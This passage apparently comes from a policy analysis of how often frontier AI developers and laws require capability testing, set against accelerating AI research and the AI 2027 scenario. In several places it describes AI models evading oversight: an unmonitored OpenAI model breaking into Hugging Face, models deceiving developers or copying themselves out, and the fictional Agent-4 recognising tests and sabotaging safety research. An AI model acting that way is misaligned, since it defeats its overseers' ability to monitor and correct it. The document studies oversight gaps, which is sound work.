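But the 30-day period starts only when Anthropic determines that a risk is significantly greater, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. If staff took six weeks to decide that a new internal model was significantly riskier, the company could publish its analysis more than ten weeks after the model went into use and still comply. No test score or increase in compute requires Anthropic to make the decision. Uncertainty about whether a risk is significantly greater can therefore delay the start of the 30 days, whereas in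 version 2.0 uncertainty about a threshold counted against the model.

Recent events show that well-informed judgements can differ widely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, in a filing that Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. This was not the determination that starts the 30-day clock. Anthropic based the announcement on what it expected from future models, so its judgement can be ahead of its test results as well as behind an outsider's judgement. Still, nearly four months separate the two dates, and in a fast software explosion a delay that long could use up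 the whole safety buffer.

Even 30 days could be too long. Under the baseline used earlier, effective compute grows about 1.2x in 30 days with no software speed-up, and about 2.7x if algorithms improve ten times as fast.

A fixed deadline also makes lateness easy to identify. Anthropic could report that a round in 2024 was three days late because the policy set a number of months. Without a deadline, a slow determination breaks no rule, so a compliance review might find nothing wrong. The current policy partly remedies this. Each Risk Report must review decisions since the previous report to use in-scope models internally, and explain how the company made them. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can ask for an external review, and one is compulsory if a report covers models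 past the threshold for automated research and omits important information from its public version. These checks could expose and discourage poor judgement, but they would mostly come after a model was in use.

A publishing schedule is also a poor guide to how often a company tests. Version 3.4 requires evaluation results for every model in a Risk Report but does not specify when the tests must take place, so Anthropic could publish on time using results that were several months old. It could also test far more often than it publishes. The August 2026 report describes a review process before internal deployment, which is earlier than anything the 30-day rule requires. The policy's timing rules would still allow Anthropic to test later.

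The staff member who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and welcomed the end of some old requirements that were "distorting our safety efforts". By Anthropic's own account, the quarterly deadline had a similar effect, although the company had already relaxed it in 2024. The staff member also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally under some conditions, when it had always been able to revise the policy.

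GovAI was cautiously favourable. It valued the transparency of the Risk Reports but said they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep.

That argument is strong for the 6x buffer, which Anthropic could not measure, and for unilateral pauses, which it no longer thought wise, but it is weaker for the testing triggers. Anthropic had missed the three-month deadline by only three days, and had then given itself twice as long. Its measure of effective compute was too rough to establish whether a model was dangerous, but Anthropic could still have used it to decide when to start an assessment. For example, a 4x rise since the last analysed model could require the company to make its determination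 within a set number of days. The reports would keep their longer schedule, and the start of the 30-day period would no longer depend on when Anthropic chose to consider the question.

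## Schedules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and in law

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also began with numerical rules for when to test their models, but both have dropped them. Their current policies call for full tests mainly before a release. Laws in California and the European Union add calendar deadlines, though mostly for reports. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists concrete timelines for testing as a shared feature of developers' policies, and gives testing before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples.

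### Google DeepMind's 6x rule

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every 6x rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also planned a safety buffer to cover the gap between evaluations, but gave no figure for it.

With a 6x interval and two months for testing and response, the buffer would need to be at least 8.7x on the earlier baseline, which assumes no software speed-up, or 18x if algorithms improved five times as fast. At the baseline pace, the three-month rule would have triggered most evaluations, because a 6x rise takes almost ten months.

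### Version 3.1: a full assessment before release

Neither number appears in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and two concern AI research. A model reaches the first if Google has used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

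Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It can skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached a threshold.

Later versions of the same model get a lighter check first. When a post-training run ends, staff compare checkpoints with the last fully assessed version on facts such as size, origin and general benchmark scores, and they may run automated versions of the danger tests. Google requires another full assessment before external deployment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

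Google runs the lighter checks more often if it finishes post-training runs more often, and small gains can together trigger a new assessment, as under Anthropic's current rule. However, Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. In a software-only explosion, much of the progress might come from better post-training on an existing base. Google would then decide whether to run a full assessment based on general benchmarks and its own judgement, even if the newest version had little in common with the first.

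### Alert thresholds

Google's full assessments centre on "early warning evaluations", which estimate how close a model is to a threshold. The company also sets an alert threshold below each critical level to warn that models may reach that level before the next full assessment.

The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is therefore a safety buffer. Google doesn't give its size in compute or months, but its glossary describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels.

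A small buffer would be hard to justify if progress sped up. With no software speed-up, a company that releases a new model every three months and needs two months for testing and response would need a buffer of about 2.5x in effective compute. It would need 4x if algorithms improved twice as fast and almost 16x if they improved five times as fast.

Under its policy, Google may run its early warning evaluations more often, or adjust the alert thresholds, if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. The pace of progress can therefore be a reason to test, even without a precise estimate of effective compute. But the policy doesn't require Google to do this, and doesn't specify what rate of progress would make the buffer inadequate. Google also has to notice the change in pace soon enough to act on it.

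Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans would consist mainly of security measures and safeguards on the model's use. If Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may instead be to update the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test has proved too easy to be informative, but it also allows Google to respond to a warning by changing the threshold that triggered it.

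Google's response could also take longer because it may not choose specific safeguards until a model reaches the threshold, since it can't always foresee which ones a future model will need. For the full automation of AI research, it recommends security level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which would involve isolating model weights and strengthening data-centre security. Google says the whole industry would have to adopt this level. A company that started this work only after the alarm would need far more than a marginal buffer.

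For most dangers, outsiders might try harder than Google's testers to get the most out of a model. But Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does itself, so besides test results, it may use information about how much its models are accelerating its own work. It could collect this information every week. However, the first research threshold requires progress to have accelerated already, so a warning based on the same evidence would have to detect a smaller acceleration first.

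### Models that Google uses only internally

A model that never leaves the company has no first external deployment, so Google sets no deadline for fully assessing it. Google does say that it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development, before and after deployment. But if it released one model and then used six successive internal models to help build its next release, its timing rule would not require a full assessment of any of the six.

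The policy has stricter rules for what it calls high-risk internal deployments, such as using a model to automate AI research. If a model has reached a research threshold, a governance body must accept the remaining risk before Google uses it in this way. At the critical levels, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. These requirements apply only after someone has found that the model reached the threshold. That finding would normally come from a full assessment, which Google is required to run only before releasing the model.

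A lower threshold closes part of this gap. It covers models with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google can't rule out them significantly undermining human control. Once a model reaches this level, Google carries out "periodic" assessments of the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk internal use. A model good enough to do most AI research would probably have reached this level first. However, the policy doesn't specify how often the assessments happen. Google also requires the safeguards for research thresholds only for external deployment and high-risk internal use, not for further development, so training could continue while the governance body considered the case.

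### OpenAI's 2x rule

OpenAI (2023) set the lowest compute trigger of the three companies. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, it planned to test its models before, during and after training, often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability. It would test whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough.

The second condition was a useful addition because a breakthrough can make the next training run far more productive before anyone has measured the gain. The condition gives testers a reason to prepare even if the company's estimate of effective compute is out of date.

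At ordinary speed, a 2x rise takes 3.8 months. If algorithms improve five times as fast, it takes 38 days. With a 6x buffer and two months for testing and response, a 2x trigger would work for speed-ups of up to exactly five times, whereas Anthropic's 4x trigger would fail once algorithms improved more than about 1.2 times as fast. The 2x trigger would require more testing, however. At the fivefold speed-up, a company would have to begin a full round every 38 days, and the rounds would overlap if each round and its response took two months.

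Under the beta framework, a model would reach OpenAI's highest risk level for autonomy if, for example, it could conduct AI research fully on its own, such as by finding and confirming a 2x improvement in compute efficiency. OpenAI wrote that such a model "could set off an intelligence explosion". Any improvement larger than 2x would also have triggered the next test, provided the company counted the gain when the model found it.

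### Version 2: tests before deployment

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the 2x rule and has no other compute trigger and no calendar interval. Its changelog doesn't include the removal among the dozen key changes it lists.

Version 2 instead applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning. It also includes agents deployed only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI's rule is stronger than Google's here, because internal use can itself require a test. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff, decides doubtful cases.

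Every model the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations" before deployment. These automated tests have preset scores that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. The advisory group can then order a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study.

OpenAI designed this system to keep up with faster releases. It said that advances in reasoning let it develop better models more often and with less training than before. It also said it would carry out periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, but not how often. If releases become more frequent and deep dives don't, the company will increasingly rely on automated tests that it last checked against older models.

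OpenAI partly allows for tests missing things. It treats the abilities found in any single attempt to bring them out as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. This shortens the response time, whereas Google can wait to choose measures until the model arrives.

During development, OpenAI tests a checkpoint only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. It may therefore miss a dangerous model whose abilities it has underestimated. A similar problem arose with monitoring, rather than testing, in July 2026, when one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief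 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about version 2, welcomed the framework's clearer structure and its attention to models that might cause harm during internal deployment. It also pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment.

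### Five times as fast, for several months

Version 2 has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, "High", when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security controls. A model reaches the upper one, "Critical", when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

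OpenAI gives two ways to recognise the Critical level. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. OpenAI's hypothetical example is an improvement like that from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

Four weeks is a fifth of 20 weeks, so at this pace six months would contain six or seven generations instead of one or two. Six months at five times the earlier pace would bring

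6 × 5 = 30 months

of progress at the 2024 rate. If "several months" meant only three, the total would still be 15 months.

OpenAI's indicator covers overall progress, not just the software speed-up. If effective compute had been growing 9x a year, progress at five times that rate would mean growth of 9^5, or about 59,000x, a year. A 6x buffer would then last about two months, and effective compute would grow 243x in six months. If raw compute kept growing at its usual 3x a year, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast as before to produce this, which might be impossible.

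The lagging indicator could still help confirm that an intelligence explosion was under way. Its baseline is fixed, so staff couldn't gradually get used to faster progress and stop counting it as unusual. Google's comparison with "historical rates" is less precise. But a company that waited for the lagging indicator would respond far too late. OpenAI says the danger at this level is that new risks could emerge too fast for its current oversight practices to identify, and that pace would have to continue for months before it met the indicator.

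*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection. It takes "several months" to mean six and estimates that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate first. Six months at five times the old speed would produce 30 months' worth, and the period of acceleration up to that speed would add more. For instance, a steady two-month climb would add six months' worth. The essay calls its estimate charitable because it assumes that the acceleration stops at 5x, when it might well continue to 10x or 20x.

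The essay compares this with Anthropic's threshold of 2x. Six months at twice the old pace would bring only a year's worth of progress.

A second objection is that nobody could establish whether OpenAI had met the condition, because the framework doesn't define a generational improvement or specify a way to compare releases or the number of months. The essay cites Epoch AI's estimate of how long pre-training algorithms take to double in efficiency, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the uncertainty of such measurements.

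That overstates the point if the old pace is known, since the interval spans only a factor of about three. But OpenAI would have to estimate both the old pace and the new one. If each estimate were that uncertain, the true value of a measured 5x acceleration could be as low as 1.6x or as high as 16x. Recent gains from reinforcement learning and tool use are even harder to measure. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty with its own records, but it would first have to decide what to count.

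The essay dismisses the leading indicator as too late to act on, because a model that outperforms the best human researchers has already passed the point of danger. It also criticises OpenAI for not providing a benchmark to identify such a model. The second criticism is stronger. OpenAI has published no such test in the framework, and a good one would give an earlier warning than the lagging indicator, because a superhuman researcher could appear some time before it had made progress five times as fast for several months.

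The critique leaves out the High threshold, which OpenAI intended as a milestone before Critical. The company wrote that by then it would need to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security required at the Critical level. This is a reasonable plan for a buffer, but reaching High doesn't shorten the time between tests, and the framework sets no date or amount of progress by which the remaining preparations must be complete.

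The essay's other concern is independence. It reports that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 described outside evaluations for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement, the only tracked category without one. It also objects to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To use the clause, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, find that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

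The essay instead proposes halting development when METR's estimate of a model's time horizon passes two months, as determined by an independent body. A good human researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The hope in the essay was that this threshold would leave roughly two years to prepare if time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months.

A published number would be harder to reinterpret than "several months". It would also respond to faster progress, because a time horizon that doubled five times as quickly would double every three weeks. But the time horizon would be difficult to measure, because evaluators would need tasks that take skilled people around two months and reliable estimates of how long those people need. If such tasks weren't ready, models could pass the limit without anyone being able to tell.

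OpenAI did not reply in the essay's short comment thread. One commenter argued for stopping development immediately, and was told that this would be ideal but that a future red line was more politically acceptable. Half a year later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. That partly addresses the complaint about self-certification, but it doesn't let an outside body decide whether a model has reached the self-improvement threshold.

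### OpenAI's unfinished replacement

Version 2 appears to be the latest Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI has published several related documents. On 28 May 2026 it released a separate framework for complying with new laws. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it didn't. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it still used the existing framework. Two weeks earlier, when OpenAI had only preliminary evidence about Astra and had paused part of its training, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that the company needed a broader approach and would revise the framework.

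OpenAI reviews the Preparedness Framework at least once a year. Astra shows that an annual review can be too slow for the thresholds as well as the tests, because OpenAI had to work out what its highest level of cyber risk required after a model had come close to that level.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would cover models the company never intends to release. It would also apply more often if the company started more runs, though one long run could still bring large gains between checks. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

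In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's protections by stage: sandboxes for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment; and protection against misuse for external deployment. Such protections also work between tests, but they don't set an interval between evaluations.

### California, the European Union and New York

A law can bind a company even if the company changes its own policy. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

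As enacted, SB 53 requires these large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. This is the closest the law comes to a calendar trigger for internal deployment, but it sets only the timing of the summaries, and developers decide how often to carry out the assessments. At the baseline rate, effective compute grows 1.7x in three months. If algorithms improved five times as fast, it would grow more than 5x, so a quarterly summary could describe models already well behind those in use.

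SB 53 sets much shorter deadlines for incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even if algorithms improved ten times as fast, effective compute would grow only about 1.6x in 15 days. A model reaching a dangerous level of ability isn't an incident, but a model deceiving its developer to get around controls is, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reports of such incidents could give the state an early warning of some dangers, though only after a model had acted on its abilities.

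The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they place one of the most capable models on the European market. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at "trigger points", which may be defined by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. This range of triggers is unusually broad, but each company chooses which to use. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the European Commission could begin fining providers of the most capable models in August 2026.

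OpenAI uses that freedom in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. The framework says the company "may from time to time" run lighter tests at appropriate trigger points, such as the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risk may have materially changed. It does not specify an amount of compute or a number of weeks.

The Code also requires developers to keep their reports on models current. OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether an update is necessary. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

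The last exception normally avoids duplicate work, because the new model will need its own report. In an intelligence explosion, a company might always be less than a month from its next planned release, so it could keep skipping updates for older models. This would do little harm as long as the releases took place. But if the company postponed a release and kept using the new model internally, it would have skipped an update without a new report to replace it.

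The European rules are weak on internal use more generally, since the duties on model reports apply to models on the market. OpenAI applies its legal framework to external deployments, and to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from models circumventing oversight. A sample framework for developers by METR (2025) has separate sections on updating model reports and on risk reports for internal use.

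The Code gives signatories two to fifteen days to file a first report on a serious incident, depending on the harm. They have two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights or a model copying itself out of the company's control.

New York's RAISE Act also sets a deadline for reporting incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. As with Anthropic's 30-day rule, the period begins when the company itself determines that an incident has occurred. Under the timetable agreed at the signing, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

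The table groups the triggers, including Anthropic's, by kind. It leaves out the raw compute thresholds that determine which models a law covers, because they don't affect when a company must test again.

| Kind of trigger | Earlier company rules, since dropped | Company rules in late 2026 | Laws and codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in effective compute | Anthropic: 4x; Google DeepMind: 6x; OpenAI: more than 2x | None | None fixed; the EU Code allows trigger points based on training compute |
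| Calendar | Anthropic: every 3 months, later 6 months of fine-tuning and similar gains; Google DeepMind: every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Anthropic: report every 3–6 months; Google: "periodic" risk assessments above one threshold | SB 53: summary of internal-use assessments every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule; EU Code: report update every 6 months, with exceptions |
| Training stage | OpenAI: tests before, during and after training | Google: lighter check after a post-training run; OpenAI: checkpoint during development if forecasts suggest severe risk | EU Code: lighter tests at stages the company may choose |
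| Deployment | None listed here | Google: full assessment before first external deployment; OpenAI: tests before releases and some internal deployments; Anthropic: analysis of a significantly more capable public model | EU Code: full assessment before a model enters the market |
| Judgement that risk or progress has changed | OpenAI: test after a major algorithmic breakthrough; Anthropic: full assessment at one officer's discretion | Anthropic: analysis within 30 days of finding an internal model significantly riskier; Google: option to test more often | EU Code: report update if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |
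| Incident | None listed here | No fixed interval for new capability tests | SB 53: report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger; EU Code: 2–15 days; RAISE Act: 72 hours, from 2027 |

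## The AI 2027 timetable set against a testing calendar

AI 2027 is the best-known attempt to put dates on the model generations of an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the month-by-month scenario in April 2025 with the forecaster Eli Lifland and three others. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. In the "race" ending, one of two, OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027.

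The AI 2027 scenario supplies dates against which to test an evaluation schedule, though it is not evidence that its events will happen. At publication, the AI 2027 team considered 2027 the single most likely year for those events, though their median dates were later, and they thought progress during 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than in the scenario. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

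### OpenBrain's models

| Model | Arrival | Progress multiplier | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5 in early 2026, 2 by January 2027 | Public release in early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Internal only |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, then 10 in June and 25 in August | Internal; a smaller version goes public in July |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 | Internal only |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 250 | Internal; senior officials get access in December |

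The progress multiplier is the number of weeks OpenBrain would need without AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with AI. It accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to run but excludes growth in compute, which AI 2027 credits with about half of normal progress. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

The multiplier also differs slightly from the software speed-up used in earlier sections, because it compares OpenBrain with the same company working without AI at the same moment, not with its own past. If the remaining ideas are harder to find, a multiplier of 10 produces less than ten times the old pace. If research without AI would have hit its limits after five to ten years, research with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

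### How the authors reached the dates

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, describes four milestones in AI capability. A superhuman coder does the coding work of AI research as well as the company's best coder, 30 times as fast and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the company's median researcher, on a logarithmic scale. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

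| Milestone | Date in scenario | Median forecast (80% interval) | Years to next milestone with human researchers only | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
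| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

For each gap, AI 2027 estimated how long human researchers would take without AI help or extra training compute, then simulated how much a rising multiplier would shorten that time. Four years of human work would take almost ten months at a constant multiplier of 5 and about two months at 25. The simulation raised the multiplier from 5 to 25 and allowed some chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. The median time from one to the other was 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

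The 19-year figure comes from a short calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that ten years of human research would produce an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher, and that five more would produce a superhuman one. Total research effort would then have grown by a factor of 15/10. The next gap is twice as wide, so they applied that factor twice:

15 × (15/10)² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the second step took ten years instead of five, the same formula would give 60 years.

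The multipliers are guesses too. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the gains they expected from changes such as smaller experiments and less wasted compute, got 5.8, and settled on 5. Extending this method to the superhuman researcher gave 417, which they rejected as too high. They relied instead on small surveys, including one of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They first estimated a 7x gain from researchers who work 30 times as fast but have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. They tripled this to account for more copies, multiplied it by 2.5 for making every copy as good as the best researcher, and then roughly halved the total, to 26, because identical copies would share blind spots. A separate survey of five current or former employees of AI companies led to 24, and they chose 25.

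Critics can fairly object that so much depends on a few people's opinions. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecasters acknowledged that they rely heavily on intuitive judgement, but replied that nobody has enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. That justifies making the forecast but gives little reason to trust any particular number of months. Their median time from superhuman to superintelligent researcher is 0.3 years, with an 80% interval from two weeks to 56 years. Three forecasters from the group FutureSearch put the same stage at one year, long enough for even a six-month schedule to test the systems twice.

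### Three-month and six-month calendars

Suppose that each model arrives on the first of its month, that superintelligence arrives on 1 December, and that OpenBrain tests its newest internal model every three or six months, in the middle of the month. Agent-2 is then the newest model for two months, Agent-3 for six, Agent-4 for two, and Agent-5 for one month before superintelligence. Which of these models get tested depends on which months the tests fall in.

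| Interval | Test months | Agent-2 | Agent-3 | Agent-4 | Agent-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Jan, Apr, Jul, Oct | Tested | Tested twice | Tested | Missed |
| 3 months | Feb, May, Aug, Nov | Tested | Tested twice | Missed | Tested |
| 3 months | Mar, Jun, Sep, Dec | Missed | Tested twice | Tested | Missed |
| 6 months | Jan, Jul | Tested | Tested | Missed | Missed |
| 6 months | Feb, Aug | Tested | Tested | Missed | Missed |
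| 6 months | Mar, Sep | Missed | Tested | Tested | Missed |
| 6 months | Apr, Oct | Missed | Tested | Tested | Missed |
| 6 months | May, Nov | Missed | Tested | Missed | Tested |
| 6 months | Jun, Dec | Missed | Tested | Missed | Missed |

None of the nine calendars includes tests of all four models. All nine include a test of Agent-3, and would also have included one of Agent-1, which was the newest model for about a year.

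A simple rule gives the same counts. If a stage lasts g months and the calendar has a random starting point, the next test is equally likely to fall at any moment in the T months after the stage begins. It falls within the stage with probability

P(tested) = g/T if g is shorter than T, and 1 otherwise

A company that tests every three months has a two-thirds chance of running a test during a two-month stage, such as Agent-2 or Agent-4. If it tests every six months, the chance is one third. For Agent-5, which lasts one month, the chances are one third and one sixth. A company must test at least every two months to be sure of testing during both the Agent-2 and Agent-4 stages.

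The chances of testing different models are not independent, because one calendar sets all the test dates. Agent-4 arrives eight months after Agent-2. If tests run every six months and one falls within Agent-2's two months, the next will come before Agent-4 arrives, and the one after that will come after Agent-5 has replaced Agent-4.

A test that begins before the next model arrives may still finish too late. If testing and response together take L months, OpenBrain can finish both before the next model arrives only if the test begins in the first g − L months of the stage. The probability falls to (g − L)/T, or to zero if L is at least g. If L is two months, as in earlier sections, OpenBrain would never finish in time for Agent-2 or Agent-4. For Agent-3, it would always finish in time if it tested every three months, and two times out of three if it tested every six. A late response could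 still help if the same safeguards worked on the next model, but Agent-5 has a different design from Agent-4 and is far more capable.

### Testing every new model

OpenBrain could instead run a full test whenever it had a new model. This would cover every generation and avoid waiting weeks for the next scheduled test. But if testing and responding to the results took two months, a process that began when Agent-4 arrived on 1 September would end just as Agent-5 appeared. The same process for Agent-5 would end a month after superintelligence arrived.

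Thorough outside reviews can take even longer. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the pace of AI research at Anthropic in 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). An 11-week review begun on Agent-4's first day would finish in mid-November.

The rule also needs a definition of a new model. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, and Agent-3 keeps its name while its multiplier rises from 4 to 25. If the multiplier rises steadily between the dates given, Agent-3's six months contain as much algorithmic progress as humans alone would make in about 70 months. A rule tied to new names would require one test at the start of that period, while a three-month calendar would require two. It would be safer to require tests both when a new model appears and every three months.

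Testing triggered by release would work much worse, since OpenBrain keeps its strongest models in-house. In the scenario, it has agreed to share models with the UK's AISI before deployment, but it defines deployment as external only, so the institute learns nothing about Agent-3. Outside evaluators get the smaller public version a week before release, and their preliminary results suggest that it is extremely dangerous. OpenBrain releases it anyway, relying on the model's resistance to misuse while it runs on the company's own servers.

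Agent-4 can also recognise many tests of its behaviour, because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. Its overseers are instead warned by its results on some safety research, which improve when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Tools that read its internal activity also flag thoughts of deception. In the AI 2027 race ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A fictional vote cannot predict a real one, but a faster testing schedule would not have changed either reason.

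### How the forecast has moved

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced their timelines model with a new one, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which pushed back the forecast date for full automation of coding by about three to five years. They admitted that the earlier model had not properly accounted for diminishing returns to software research. It had also left out the compute that experiments need, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding.

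The forecast climb after that point also became slower. In the old model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new one, with median settings, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if AI systems improved only in research taste, their judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. Uncertainty remained large, with a 38% chance in the new model of a climb at least as fast as the old median.

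Periodic testing keeps up better if progress is slower than AI 2027 predicts. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, Agent-2 and Agent-4 would each be the newest model for about three months, just long enough for tests held every three months to reach both. In July they raised the estimate to 75%, which would shorten those stages to 2.7 months and lower the chance of a test during each to 89%.

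Critics objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the authors themselves estimated that the speed-up from AI assistance was at only 17% of its predicted level. The objection is serious because the whole climb depends on that speed-up. The authors pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction, but revenue is only indirect evidence about research.

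Their forecasts had already begun to move earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that by August they preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers, because nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to full automation.

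The largest change came on 10 November, days after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

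That is a large revision to base mainly on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3x to 3x. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

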